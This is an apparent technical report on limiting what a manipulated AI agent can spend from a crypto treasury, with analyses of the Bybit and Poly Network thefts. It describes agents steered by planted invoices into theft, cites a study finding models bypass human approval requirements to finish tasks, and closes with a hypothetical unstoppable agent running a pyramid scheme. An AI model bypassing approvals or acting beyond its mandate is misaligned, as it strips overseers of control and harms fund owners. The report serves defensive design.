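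For contract calls, the closest evidence is Ghosh's set of 140 scripted attacks. An allowlist of contracts, functions, spenders and recipients stopped 100 of them and reduced the attackers' total gains from $12.18 million to $558,000. It also refused a sixth of the legitimate activity. Ghosh designed the attacks himself, and many used contracts that weren't on the list, which makes the allowlist look more effective. In the 40 attacks that got through, conditions on the blockchain changed between the check and the execution. Half were swaps at manipulated prices, and half involved a token whose owner had raised its transfer fee.

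### How much can an attacker take within the policy?

The company can calculate its maximum loss from the policy's limits. Suppose each call can move up to 1,000 dollars, the signer accepts one call a minute, and there is no daily limit. A manipulated agent can then make 1,440 calls and spend 1.44 million dollars a day, or the whole balance if that's smaller. With a daily limit of 5,000 dollars, it can spend no more than that each day.

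| Time until someone stops the agent | No daily limit | At most 5,000 dollars in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| 24 hours | 1,440,000 | 5,000 |
| 60 hours (Friday evening to Monday morning) | 3,600,000 | 15,000 |

A cap on each call does little by itself, because software can repeat the call many times. A cumulative limit matters far more, and it should cover any 24-hour period. If a limit of 5,000 dollars resets at midnight, an attacker can spend 5,000 dollars just before midnight and another 5,000 just after.

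These figures assume that the signer counts correctly, which is difficult when the host supplies the running total or several requests arrive at once. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, handles simultaneous requests by reserving each amount before signing and counting outstanding reservations toward the total. The amount stays counted after signing because the agent could still submit the transaction later.

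If the treasury pays only listed suppliers, an outsider who manipulates the agent can cause overpayments but gains nothing unless he controls a supplier's account. The company can ask an honest supplier for a refund. A separate limit for each supplier caps what a thief can take through any one stolen account, and it should reflect what that supplier normally bills.

The treasury also needs a limit on network fees, which the agent sets in each transaction, because the limits on arguments and value don't cover them. A manipulated agent could attach an enormous fee to a genuine 250 USDC payment and use up the account's ether.

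Any spending limit low enough to meaningfully reduce losses will sometimes block legitimate work. With a daily limit of 5,000 dollars, the agent can't pay a 6,000-dollar invoice. The company could send larger payments to a person for approval, which keeps the automatic limit low but delays those payments.

### Bad prices on a permitted swap

A swap can lose money even when the contract, the function and the recipient are all correct. Many exchanges on Ethereum set prices from the amounts of two currencies in a pool. In a common design, the product of the two amounts stays constant, apart from fees. If a pool contains 1,000,000 USDC and 400 ether, the price is 2,500 USDC per ether. Buying ether adds USDC to the pool and removes ether, which raises the price of the remaining ether.

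Suppose the treasury's agent swaps 10,000 USDC in this pool. It should receive just under 4 ether. Pending transactions are often public, so an attacker can see the swap coming and place his own trades on either side of it:

1. He buys ether with about 414,000 USDC, which doubles the price to 5,000.
2. The treasury's swap goes through and returns just under 2 ether.
3. He sells his ether back to the pool for about 419,000 USDC.

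In what traders call a sandwich attack, the attacker gains about 5,000 USDC before fees, and the treasury loses about half the value of its swap.

The usual protection is a swap function argument that sets the minimum amount to receive. If the treasury's minimum were 3.9 ether, the swap in step 2 would fail and the company would lose only the network fee. But the agent chooses this argument, and a manipulated agent can set it to zero. In ten of Ghosh's scenarios that included swaps with the minimum at zero, the attacker read the pending transaction and, with no defence in place, took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. The allowlist stopped none of these attacks because it didn't check the minimum.

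A policy can check a swap's minimum output, but choosing the right number is awkward. Suppose the rule allows swaps of exactly 10,000 USDC and requires the minimum output to be set to at least 3.8 ether. If the price of ether rises above about 2,630 USDC, the pool can no longer return 3.8 ether and every permitted swap fails. If the price falls to 2,000 USDC, a fair swap returns about 5 ether, and an attacker can take 1.2 of them, worth 2,400 USDC, without breaking the rule. Somebody would have to update the rule constantly, or the enclave would need a current price. A hostile host could supply a false price, so the price should come with a timestamp and a signature from a source the company trusts.

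Ghosh's guard uses a simulation and a price feed to calculate the minimum acceptable result for a swap, whatever the agent requested, and a wallet contract cancels the transaction if the result falls below it. None of the manipulated swaps in his tests made money for the attacker with these checks in place. The guard has a 1% tolerance, and he warns that in other conditions a well-informed attacker could take roughly that much of each swap.

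Small losses can also accumulate. In another of Ghosh's attacks, the agent made 20 to 30 swaps that each lost about 1.8%, which was within the limit for a single transaction. Without protection, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. A limit of $5,000 on total losses per session kept the gain below $4,800, but the attacker could start again in the next session. The limit counted ordinary trading costs as losses, so in a separate test it blocked 9 of 200 legitimate transactions.

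A minimum output compares the swap with the market price, so it doesn't help when that price is misleading. Patlan and colleagues describe how an attacker could use many fake accounts to praise a token he already owns. An agent that trades on social media sentiment would buy the token at the inflated price, and the attacker would sell. The treasury company avoids this by listing only one pair of currencies. A trading agent with hundreds of whitelisted tokens would not have this protection, and its maximum loss would depend on how much the policy let it put into each one.

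## When does an allowed selector do something its author did not intend?

An enclave can enforce a whitelist perfectly and still approve a theft if an entry permits more than its author realised. A listed function that looks harmless may give somebody lasting authority over the money or contain a second call in its arguments. The code behind it may also change after the company lists it. Some signatures move money without being transactions, so a list of functions doesn't apply to them.

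### Approvals outlast the signature

The treasury's `approve` entry lets the agent have the USDC contract record an allowance for a spender. This moves no money at first. The spender collects the tokens later, in a separate transaction that needs no signature from the treasury's key, so the signer can refuse only when the agent requests the approval.

A daily limit that counts only `transfer` calls misses the exposure from approvals. An approval for 50,000 USDC should count as 50,000 USDC spent as soon as the key signs it, even though the balance hasn't changed yet.

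An allowance also has no expiry date. If the agent gives the exchange an unlimited one, it will still cover USDC that customers pay in next year. Removing `approve` from the whitelist or switching off the signer doesn't cancel it. Somebody has to call `approve` again with an amount of zero, so it makes sense for the policy to accept zero approvals for any spender.

Restricting the spender to the exchange keeps an attacker from naming himself as spender, but the company is still exposed to bugs in the exchange's code. If a bug lets strangers use other customers' allowances, the company can lose its whole allowance or balance, whichever is smaller. The usual defence is to approve exactly the amount of the next swap, so that no allowance is left afterwards. This costs an extra network fee each time.

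USDC has another function, `increaseAllowance`, that adds to the existing allowance instead of replacing it. A cap of 10,000 USDC per call keeps the allowance set by `approve` at or below 10,000, but a hundred calls to `increaseAllowance` under the same cap could add a million. The treasury doesn't need `increaseAllowance`, so it should stay off the list.

Other functions give away control without specifying an amount. `setApprovalForAll`, common in contracts for digital collectibles, lets one operator take everything the account holds in a collection. Others change a contract's owner or install a new module in a smart account. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) proposes that credentials for routine withdrawals should never be able to authorize delegations, modules, ownership transfers, upgrades or arbitrary token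 approvals, even when the call itself transfers nothing. These would need a separate approval process. The treasury needs `approve` to swap, but approving an exact amount for one fixed spender is much more limited than an arbitrary approval.

Syed and colleagues tested a small version of their design, which rejected 1,200 bad requests and accepted 3,000 valid ones. But the requests were ready-made records with a field for the type of operation, so the test didn't involve parsing real transactions. The results are therefore weak evidence that a signer would recognise an ownership transfer inside a batch.

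### Calls inside other calls

Many exchange contracts have a `multicall` function, which takes a list of encoded calls and runs them in order. In the common version, each inner call goes to the exchange contract itself and runs as if the customer had made it directly. Whitelisting `multicall` is therefore nearly the same as whitelisting every function in that contract.

Listing `multicall` also lets an agent bypass limits on functions that are already on the list. For example, the treasury's swap entry might require the ether to go back to the treasury's own account. A manipulated agent can put the same swap inside a `multicall` with the attacker as recipient. The signer approves it because `multicall` is listed, and doesn't check the recipient because that rule belongs to the swap entry.

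A smart account's `execute` function is even broader. It typically takes a target address, a value and calldata, so the caller can make the account call any contract. Whitelisting `execute` on the company's own smart account therefore permits everything the account can do, even if it is the only function on the list.

The simplest defence is to leave such functions off the list. If the company needs them, the signer has to unpack the arguments and judge each inner call as if the agent had requested it separately:

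```
check(call):
    if the call is to a known wrapper function:
        unpack its inner calls
        SIGN only if check(inner call) = SIGN for every one
    otherwise:
        apply the whitelist to the call
```

The inner calls may contain wrappers too, so the signer needs a depth limit and should refuse anything it can't decode. It also has to add up the amounts across the batch.

Some arguments can't be fully unpacked using the standard encoding alone. The `execute` function in Uniswap's Universal Router takes a string of one-byte command codes and a list of inputs, and the meaning of each input depends on its code. An ordinary contract interface describes both arguments only as bytes. A signer without a decoder written for that router can tell that the agent is calling it, but not which operations the call would perform.

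### Delegatecall and the Bybit theft

Some smart accounts let the caller choose how an inner call runs. An ordinary call runs the target's code on the target's storage, the numbered slots where a contract keeps its records. A `delegatecall` runs the target's code on the account's storage instead, so whoever chooses the code can rewrite the account's records, including the record of who controls it.

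*A Survey of Security Vulnerabilities in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2021) describes an early case, an attack on Parity's shared wallets in July 2017. The wallets used `delegatecall` to pass unrecognised calls to a common library. The attacker used this to make himself a wallet's only owner, then emptied it with a second transaction. The survey recommends libraries that store no data. This protects against a careless library author, but not against an attacker who can supply the library.

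In the Bybit theft of 21 February 2025, the attackers did supply it. They took more than $1.4 billion from one of the exchange's wallets, including 401,347 ether. This was the largest crypto theft on record until October 2026, when Binance lost an estimated $6.3 billion, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

Bybit kept the money in a smart account made by a company called Safe, and at least three people had to sign each transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, written for the security consultancy NCC Group. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and added code to the website on which customers approve transactions. The code acted only when a Bybit employee tried to sign. It replaced the transaction, obtained the signature, then put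 the original details back next to the new signature.

| Field | An ordinary ether payment from the wallet | What Bybit's employees signed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The recipient | The attackers' contract |
| Value | The amount of ether | Zero |
| Calldata | Empty | A call to `transfer(address,uint256)` |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a `delegatecall` |

The calldata began with `0xa9059cbb`, the same selector as every supplier payment in the treasury example. But the attackers' `transfer` function copied its first argument, normally the recipient's address, into storage slot 0 instead of moving tokens. An ordinary call would have changed only the attackers' own contract, but this was a `delegatecall`, so it changed slot 0 of Bybit's wallet. The security company BlockSec explains that this slot holds the address of the code a Safe wallet uses to check signatures and move money. The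 attackers gave the address of their replacement code as the "recipient", which let them withdraw everything. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* also describes the overwriting of slot 0.

The attackers wrote the contract and could have given the function any name, so the theft didn't technically depend on the `transfer` selector. The name may have helped disguise the call, though probably not on the website, where Rivas and colleagues think the signers saw the original payment. It would have mattered more to someone who read the fields on a hardware wallet. Bybit had made a genuine token transfer through `delegatecall` on 14 January, so the combination might have looked familiar. Rivas and colleagues don't establish which hardware wallets the signers used, and some models would have shown them nothing readable.

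A policy that checked only the inner call's selector would have approved this call. Also checking the inner target, or requiring operation 0, would have blocked it. A signer should check both the target and the operation, because even a trusted target isn't safe under `delegatecall`. The genuine USDC code would use the smart account's storage as its table of balances and could corrupt it.

A complete ban on `delegatecall` would stop Safe wallets from sending batches through a helper contract. The policy could instead permit that one helper and unpack the calls in each batch. Rivas and colleagues prefer a purpose-built wallet that can send ether and tokens and has no general `delegatecall`. They also suggest that an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies might have prevented the theft.

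*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) attributes the theft to phishing of the signers, while the forensic investigation found that the website had been altered. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes the interim report by Sygnia, which examined the website's files. *The Audit Gap* usefully points out that auditors had reviewed the wallet contract but not the interface through which people approved its transactions. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) likewise criticises the lack of an independent check on what the signers were approving. An enclave that decodes the message itself can provide this check, but only if its policy covers the inner call and the operation field.

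### Selectors that match by design

A selector is so short that an attacker can find a second function name with the same selector. Each new name has a one in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) chance of matching a given selector. A program that computes ten million hashes a second can try 4.3 billion names in roughly seven minutes, with about a 63% chance of finding at least one match.

An attacker who finds another function name with the same selector as a whitelisted function gains nothing if the whitelist entry fixes both the contract's address and the selector. The contract uses the same four bytes to decide which function to run, and Solidity's compiler rejects a contract with two callable functions that share a selector, so the call runs the function that the company already listed. The match could still mislead a person, since many wallets look selectors up in a public directory of names and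 may display the wrong one.

An allowed selector can run an unintended function when the contract is a proxy, which forwards calls to code stored at another address, called the implementation, and runs that code by `delegatecall`. A proxy usually has a few administrative functions of its own. The compiler checks the two contracts separately, so a function in the proxy can have the same selector as one in the implementation. When that selector is called, the proxy runs its own function. A company that read only the implementation might therefore allow the selector for `collectInterest()` and unknowingly permit an administrative function.

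Many proxies avoid this by running administrative functions only for one designated address and forwarding calls from all others. The treasury's agent should never use that address. Whoever adds the entry can also compute and compare the two contracts' selectors. With 100 functions across both contracts, the chance of an accidental match is about one in 870,000, so a match would strongly suggest that someone arranged it.

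### The Poly Network theft

Matching selectors are most dangerous when a contract calculates a selector from user-supplied text. On 10 August 2021 an attacker took more than $600 million from Poly Network's bridge, which locked tokens on one blockchain and released equivalent ones on another. Trusted parties called keepers signed blocks from the first chain. On the second chain, a manager contract checked their signatures and made the calls the blocks contained.

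mudit.blog's *Poly Network Hack Analysis* explains the method. A user could choose almost any target contract and any method name. To restrict the choice, the manager always added the argument types `(bytes,bytes,uint64)` to the name before hashing it. A separate contract stored the keepers' public keys and had a function for replacing them, `putCurEpochConPubKeyBytes(bytes)`. Its argument types were different, so the manager should never have been able to produce its selector.

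The attacker found that the meaningless name `f1121318093`, with the manager's argument types added, has the same selector as the function that sets the keepers (`0x41973cd9`, according to the exchange Kraken). The contract with the keys accepted the call because the manager was its owner. The call made the attacker the only keeper, and he then signed false blocks that released tokens nobody had locked.

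*Selector Collision Attack*, from the blockchain project Conflux, lists the collision among the key reasons for the theft. mudit.blog instead identifies the root cause as the manager's permission to replace the keepers. BlockSec's *The Further Analysis of the Poly Network Attack* (2021) adds that the relayer, the program that carried messages from the first chain, didn't validate them properly. The attacker needed the collision because the fixed argument types blocked the direct route. But finding one was the easiest step, and a longer selector wouldn't have fixed the permissions. A short list of permitted target contracts would have stopped the call regardless of its selector.

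The attacker had returned nearly all the money within days, Fortune (2021) reported, and said he would not claim a $500,000 reward.

A signer has the same problem if a whitelisted function takes a method name or selector as an argument. As with any other wrapper, the signer should work out which call the contract will make and check that call's target and selector against the whitelist.

### Contracts that change after listing

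Proxies also let a developer replace the code behind a listed function. The proxy's address and its own code stay the same, and only the implementation address it stores changes. USDC works this way on Ethereum. If Circle installed a new implementation, the treasury's `transfer` entry would stay the same, but calls to `transfer` would run the new code.

Upgrades to the USDC contract add little risk for the treasury, because most upgrades are legitimate and Circle could freeze the company's USDC anyway. The exchange is riskier because a small team may control its upgrades with a single key, and anyone who steals that key can make the whitelisted swap function keep the customer's money.

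The company can defend itself by recording a hash of the implementation's code when it whitelists the function. Before each signature, the signer looks up the current implementation's address, gets the hash of its code and refuses to sign if it differs from the recorded one. Hashing the proxy's code would not detect an upgrade, because an upgrade leaves that code unchanged. Some systems divide their functions among several implementations, or look up the implementation's address in a third contract, so the signer has to find the implementation the same way the whitelisted call would.

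An enclave has to get these facts through a host that may falsify them. On Ethereum, the enclave can check them because each block header commits to every contract's code hash and storage. The host can supply a short proof for the values the enclave needs, and the enclave can check that proof against a recent header. The enclave still needs a trustworthy way to obtain the header, such as a light client.

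The check also happens too early, because an ordinary Ethereum transaction has no expiry date. A hostile host could hold the signed swap until after an upgrade and then submit it. If the company notices in time, it can cancel the delayed transaction by getting another one with the same serial number onto the chain first. Closing the gap completely requires a check during execution, which only a contract can make.

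A code hash doesn't cover a contract's settings either. The owner of a token like the one in Ghosh's tests can often raise its transfer fee by changing one stored number, and the code hash would still match. The company could also require the important settings to match fixed values, but a contract may depend on prices and other contracts that change constantly.

After a legitimate upgrade, every call to the contract stops until someone reviews the new code and records its hash. The delay would be an annoyance for the treasury's swaps, but an agent that has to sell assets quickly in a falling market could lose more from the delay than from the attack the hash check prevents.

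### Typed messages

Bybit's employees signed a typed message rather than a transaction. The attackers then put that message in their own transaction, which a Safe wallet accepts from anyone if it carries enough valid signatures. A whitelist that applied only to transactions would not have checked the message the employees signed.

EIP-712, the Ethereum standard for typed messages, divides each one into two parts. The first, the domain, identifies the application, normally by a name, a chain number and the address of the contract that will verify the signature. The second contains named fields, such as `spender` and `value`. A policy engine can read these, which makes typed messages much safer to permit than bare hashes. But if a field contains another contract call, the standard doesn't decode it. The fields of Bybit's message were readable, but the inner call appeared only as a string of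 hexadecimal digits.

A policy can also check the wrong part of a readable message. An older sample policy from Turnkey permitted any message with the type `Permit` and the domain name "USD Coin". Turnkey now warns that the name "is not a security boundary", because anyone can deploy a contract that uses it. The policy should instead require a specific chain ID and verifying contract.

A permit signed for an impostor's contract wouldn't release genuine USDC, because the domain is part of what the key signs. The greater danger is that the sample policy sets no conditions on the message. Turnkey acknowledges that the policy allows any spender, value and deadline, including an unlimited approval. An attacker who controlled the agent could get a permit for the treasury's whole balance without breaking the policy.

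Each kind of message needs its own limits:

| Signed message | Effect | What the policy should fix |
|---|---|---|
| USDC `Permit` | Gives a spender an allowance | Chain, USDC contract, spender, amount, deadline |
| USDC `TransferWithAuthorization` | Moves tokens directly | Chain, USDC contract, recipient, amount |
| Batch message for Permit2, Uniswap's shared approval contract | Lets a spender move several tokens | Chain, Permit2 contract, spender, every token and amount |
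| `ApproveAgent` on the exchange Hyperliquid | Authorises another key | Network and agent address in the message |
| EIP-7702 authorisation | Attaches a contract's code to the account | Contract address, chain, serial number |

No single rule about domains is enough. For example, according to Turnkey, Hyperliquid's messages set the verifying contract to zero and use a chain number that the client chooses. Neither value identifies Hyperliquid, so the policy has to rely on fields in the message.

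Permits are also harder to monitor than ordinary approvals. An `approve` call appears on the blockchain as soon as it takes effect, so the company can look for allowances it didn't expect. A signed permit may exist only on the attacker's computer until he uses it. If the company discovers that its agent was manipulated last week, it needs the signer's records to know which permits are outstanding.

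The treasury can avoid all this by refusing every typed message, because it pays suppliers and makes swaps with ordinary transactions. An agent that pays for web services through x402 can't do this, since x402 payments in USDC normally use `TransferWithAuthorization`. Its policy would have to limit the recipient and amount in each message and count the amount towards the same daily limit as its transactions.

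### EIP-7702 authorisations and raw payloads

An EIP-7702 authorisation grants more power than a permit because it attaches code to the account, and other people's transactions can then run that code with access to the account's funds. Turnkey's sample rules allow authorisations only for named contracts on named chains, and can also fix the nonce so that the agent can sign just one authorisation.

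Turnkey's comparison of the addresses in these rules is case-sensitive and includes the mix of uppercase and lowercase letters that Ethereum uses as a checksum, so an address written all in lowercase never matches. This mistake blocks legitimate requests if the rule permits a contract, and disables the prohibition if the rule forbids one.

Authorisations can also reach the signer by a route on which a rule doesn't apply:

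- An authorisation for chain number 0 works on every compatible chain, and Turnkey provides a rule that denies it. But Turnkey's operation for signing several raw payloads at once doesn't supply the field which that rule reads. The rule therefore can't block the authorisation there, and the company needs another one that checks the declared format.
- The rule about the declared format misses an authorisation that the agent submits as plain text or hexadecimal. If a key must never sign one, Turnkey advises allowing raw signing only for typed messages.
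- An older sample that denied the signing of ready-made hashes applied to only one version of the operation. Turnkey now points to a broader category that covers the older version and the batch operation too.
- The rule against type 4 transactions doesn't apply to those that Turnkey builds itself, in its operations for sending a transaction and for removing attached code. The company should deny the agent these operations separately.

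None of these gaps affects the treasury if its policy allows only its few transactions, because the default refusal covers everything else.

Attackers already use these authorisations. The *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report*, from the security company Beosin, describes copies of well-known websites that hide one behind an ordinary-looking signature request. A much larger case followed on 29 October 2026, when attackers gained access to Binance's internal signing service. Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* reports that they used 50 authorisations signed with the key of one busy hot wallet. They needed so many because an authorisation works only if its serial number matches the account's current one, and the wallet's own transactions kept changing that number. The attached code then swept out the wallet's ether and tokens.

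Stopping the signing service didn't stop this code. According to Finance.ua's *Binance опубликовала предварительный отчет по ограблению*, a summary of the exchange's preliminary report, Binance suspended withdrawals but had to send further transactions to remove the authorisations from the blockchain. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56 UTC, about three and a half hours after the sweep began. Even a company that bans all authorisations should therefore keep a tested way for administrators to remove one, with a credential the agent can't use.

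A ban on authorisations wouldn't have saved most of Binance's money. TRM Labs reconstructed the attack and found that the attackers emptied wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary signed transfers, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*. Protos considers the authorisations mainly a convenience for attackers who could already get the wallet's key to sign. Blocking the transfers would have required limits on recipients and amounts that the attackers couldn't bypass or change.

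## Who can change the whitelist, and what if they are compromised?

Anyone who can edit the whitelist can steal the money without obtaining the key, so permission to edit it gives a thief about as much power as the key would. For example, a thief with the policy administrator's credential can steal 40,000 USDC from the treasury by adding his own address to the supplier list and emailing the agent an invoice. The agent requests the payment, the policy permits it, and the enclave correctly signs it. Attestation still passes because the program hasn't changed.

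### Routes to a bad policy

The most obvious way to compromise the whitelist is to steal an administrator's credential. Turnkey's *Best practices* notes that anyone with a user's API key has the same access as that user. It also warns against giving new users permissions before verifying them, because an attacker who gets the sign-up link could receive those permissions.

A dishonest administrator can misuse the access they already have, without stealing anything. The risk from the provider's own staff depends on what the provider can change. Turnkey says it has no write access to its customers' organisations. At the custody company BitGo, support staff can unlock a customer's policy after a video identity check, so an attacker might try to impersonate the customer.

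Mistakes can do the same damage. To change an allowlist on Circle's agent wallets, the customer first resets the rules for the relevant blockchain, then enters the ones to keep. After the reset, transfer limits return to a default of 100 USDC a month, but Circle documents no such default for allowlists. The agent may therefore be able to call any contract between the two commands, so it makes sense to log the agent out before the reset.

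An agent can remain an administrator by accident. Turnkey describes a server-side setup in which the agent's user starts with full administrative rights, writes its own policies and then loses those rights. If the last step fails, the agent keeps unrestricted access to the wallet. Turnkey recommends that the owner create the agent's user without those rights.

An attacker can also get around the policy without changing it, by uploading a false contract interface, the file from which Turnkey's engine takes argument names. Suppose the exchange's swap function takes two addresses, one for the recipient of the ether and one for a referrer who earns a small fee, and the policy requires `recipient` to be the treasury's account. If the file reverses the two names, the engine checks the referrer's address instead, and the attacker can receive the ether. Someone reviewing only the policies would not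 notice the change.

| Route | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Stolen administrator credential | An edit under the real administrator's name |
| Dishonest administrator | The same edit, which he can blame on a thief |
| Provider's staff deceived into unlocking a policy | An unlock request and an edit, if the provider logs both |
| Mistaken edit | An edit that looks routine |
| Failed setup | The agent's name on the list of top-level administrators |
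| False contract interface | An upload, but no policy edit |

If a host supplies an old policy, there is no edit to find. The other cases should leave some evidence, but the company has to look in the right place, and an attacker who can delete the logs can remove the evidence.

### Approvals and delays

The simplest defence is to give the agent and the administrator separate credentials. At Turnkey, an agent's user can change policies only if it can meet the root quorum's threshold alone or if a policy allows it. The second case is dangerous because a user that can create policies can grant itself further permissions. If the treasury's agent could add new suppliers as their invoices arrive, an attacker could plant an invoice to get added.

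If several people must approve each edit to the whitelist, a thief can't change it with one stolen credential. Fireblocks' *Define Approval Quorums* describes a threshold of administrators who must approve policy changes, new addresses and new users. Any one of them can reject a request before it reaches the threshold. If new users didn't need this approval, a thief could add a second administrator account he controls and use that account to approve his edit.

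BitGo customers can choose to require approval for policy changes. If they do, nobody can approve their own change, according to BitGo's *Update Policy Rules*. Ripple advises stricter rules for changing policies than for routine operations.

A delay gives people time to notice a bad edit. BitGo's *Creating, Configuring, and Archiving Policies* describes a lock that takes effect 48 hours after a customer starts setting up a policy, so that an attacker who compromises the wallet later can't remove its restrictions. To edit a locked policy, the customer requests an unlock period of up to 48 hours. By default this seems to require a 15-minute video call with a government-issued photo ID, though customers can choose an automated liveness check instead. BitGo's *Editing Locked Policies / Unlocking Policies* calls this "intentional friction". Each policy has its own lock, so unlocking one leaves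 the others locked.

But the lock applies to every change, including one that makes the policy stricter. If a thief takes over a supplier's account, the finance director has to wait for an unlock before he can remove the supplier. It would be better to delay only changes that widen the policy.

Software can't always tell whether a policy change lets the agent do more. Deleting an entry from a blocklist does, while deleting one from an allowlist restricts the agent, and editing a long condition may permit some actions and block others. Because Turnkey's deny policies override its allow policies, adding a deny policy can only restrict the agent. The signer could accept new deny policies immediately and delay all other changes.

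Turnkey recommends deny policies as "circuit breakers" that a program can switch on when it detects unusual behaviour. That program's credential needs tight limits, because if it can create any kind of policy, a thief could do as much with it as with the finance director's. A safer option, also in Turnkey's documentation, is a rule that lets the agent's user delete itself and no other user. The company can keep a copy of the agent's credential somewhere safe and use it to shut the agent out. An attacker who has that credential could use this rule only to stop the agent.

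*Secure multisig best practices*, a guide to wallets that several people control, recommends a mandatory delay after a transaction is approved and before it is executed, with a smaller group able to veto it. In an emergency, two more signers than usual could together skip the delay. The same arrangement would suit additions to a whitelist. The enclave itself has to enforce the delay, because a thief who sends it requests directly can bypass a delay that only the administration website enforces.

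### One bad entry at the treasury company

Suppose the treasury company requires two administrators to approve every whitelist edit, delays additions by 72 hours and alerts all administrators to each request. At six on Friday evening, a thief using the finance director's stolen credential submits a new payment entry that would permit `transfer` calls to his own address, which he labels as an existing supplier's new account.

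The thief needed the director's credential because the agent's can't submit a whitelist edit. The request now needs the engineer's approval. The attack fails if he phones the supplier on a number the company already had. But if he approves the request because it appears to come from the director, the second approval adds no protection.

The entry would then take effect at six on Monday evening. The director sees the alert on Monday morning, adds a deny policy for the address, cancels the edit and has the stolen credential removed. A delay of 24 or 48 hours would have ended during the weekend, when nobody was at work. The alert should also go somewhere other than the director's email, since a thief who controls that account can delete the alert.

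If nobody notices, the agent pays the thief's invoice. The company can still limit the loss with a standing deny policy for any transfer above 5,000 USDC, because the thief's new entry can't override it. But a user who can create policies can also give himself permission to delete them, so the company needs a second deny policy that stops everyone except the root quorum from editing or deleting policies. Deny policies can fail when a condition causes an error, so each allow policy still needs its own cap, with the deny policies as a backup.

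Signed policy versions help with the investigation, but they don't prevent any of this. Turnkey's *Verifiable data* claims that its signatures and timestamps make the audit trail verifiable from end to end. Turnkey's *Launch checklist* recommends that customers log each activity's identifier and date, the credentials that approved it and any policies involved. With these records, the company can establish which credentials approved the bad entry and which payments followed. But neither the policy's signature nor Turnkey's policy-outcome proofs show that the real director requested the edit.

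Restoring the old policy may not stop the thief from taking tokens. If he also made himself a permitted spender and got the agent to call `approve`, someone has to set his allowance to zero before he uses it.

### The agent must not reach the approval channel

Requiring a person's approval protects the policy only if the agent can't give that approval itself. Circle emails the user a one-time password to log in to an agent wallet, and another to confirm each policy change. Circle tells users never to give an agent unrestricted access to that email account, because anyone who can read the inbox can log in and change the spending policies. The user should enter these passwords personally.

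This matters a lot at the treasury company, where the agent's job is to read email. Invoices need their own mailbox, and no forwarding rule should send approval codes to it. The agent also shouldn't have access to any account that can reset the approval mailbox's password. The same applies to other approval methods. If the director approves changes in a browser that the agent can operate, the agent can approve them itself.

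Even without an attacker, the agent might look for a way to raise a 5,000 USDC limit that stops it from paying a genuine 6,000 USDC invoice. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models will often bypass a human approval requirement on their own initiative when it blocks their task.

### How many people should be able to override the policy?

The root quorum bypasses every policy because, according to Turnkey's *Root quorum*, nothing else could rescue an organisation whose policies are so strict that nobody can change them. By default, the quorum is just the user who created the organisation, so an attacker who steals that one user's credential can take full control of the organisation.

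Raising the number of approvals makes theft harder but also makes it easier for the company to lock itself out. If *k* of *n* people must approve, a thief needs *k* credentials, and the company loses control when *n* − *k* + 1 are lost. The percentages below assume that each credential has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss in a year, all independent:

| Quorum | Thefts needed | Losses that lock out the company | Chance of takeover | Chance of lockout |
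|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Adding people without raising the threshold makes a takeover more likely. The real risks are probably higher than these figures, because one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues and one IT administrator may manage all their laptops.

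Turnkey recommends a quorum of at least three members with a threshold of at least two, counting only credentials that still work. A company should replace a member before that person leaves, because neither it nor Turnkey can repair the quorum once there are fewer working credentials than the threshold. Turnkey also suggests keeping one credential in a safe, so that staff departures alone can't exhaust the quorum.

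For low-value consumer wallets, Turnkey suggests a one-of-two quorum of the user and the business that provides the wallet. The business can then help a user who is locked out, but it can also take the user's money, and so can anyone who steals its credential.

Catena sells software that controls agents' payments, with Turnkey as its technology partner. Its *Binding Policy to Money* makes a much stronger claim about insiders, that neither the agent nor Catena can move funds alone and that there is no master key to misuse. If its customers' accounts have an ordinary Turnkey root quorum, whoever can meet the threshold has something very close to a master key, and Catena doesn't say who that is.

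### A key that nobody can stop

A designer can avoid this risk by having no administrator. The enclave generates the key, the whitelist is part of the enclave's measured image, and nobody has credentials to change either. An attacker then can't widen the list, but the owner can't remove an exchange after a hack or recover the money if the agent goes wrong. Whoever runs the host can still switch the signer off, which leaves the funds stuck.

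An agent that runs on a decentralised network may be difficult even to switch off. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) describe a partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain project Oasis that lets developers run agents on a network of TEEs. They worry about an agent that has its own funds and that no one can stop. A bank can freeze an account at a government's request, but a blockchain has no equivalent institution, and the agent's address doesn't reveal who runs it.

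In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, which keeps attracting victims even if the agent shuts down. If the agent is still running, it can use the proceeds to pay for computing power or hire people who don't know that their employer is a program.

This argument is based on the properties of the technology, not on an observed case. Marino and Juels acknowledge several gaps in it. Exchanges can identify customers when they convert crypto to ordinary money, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and some contracts have a built-in way to halt them. The issuer could therefore freeze the treasury's USDC, but the funds of an agent that holds only ether would be much harder for anyone to control. Marino and Juels also respond to the objection that these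 are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator, arguing that agents can operate on a larger scale and may pursue harmful intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

Marino and Juels want researchers to study spending limits for agents, wallets that also require a human signature, reversible transactions and kill switches for contracts. They would apply these controls only to agents, partly because other blockchain users probably wouldn't accept them.

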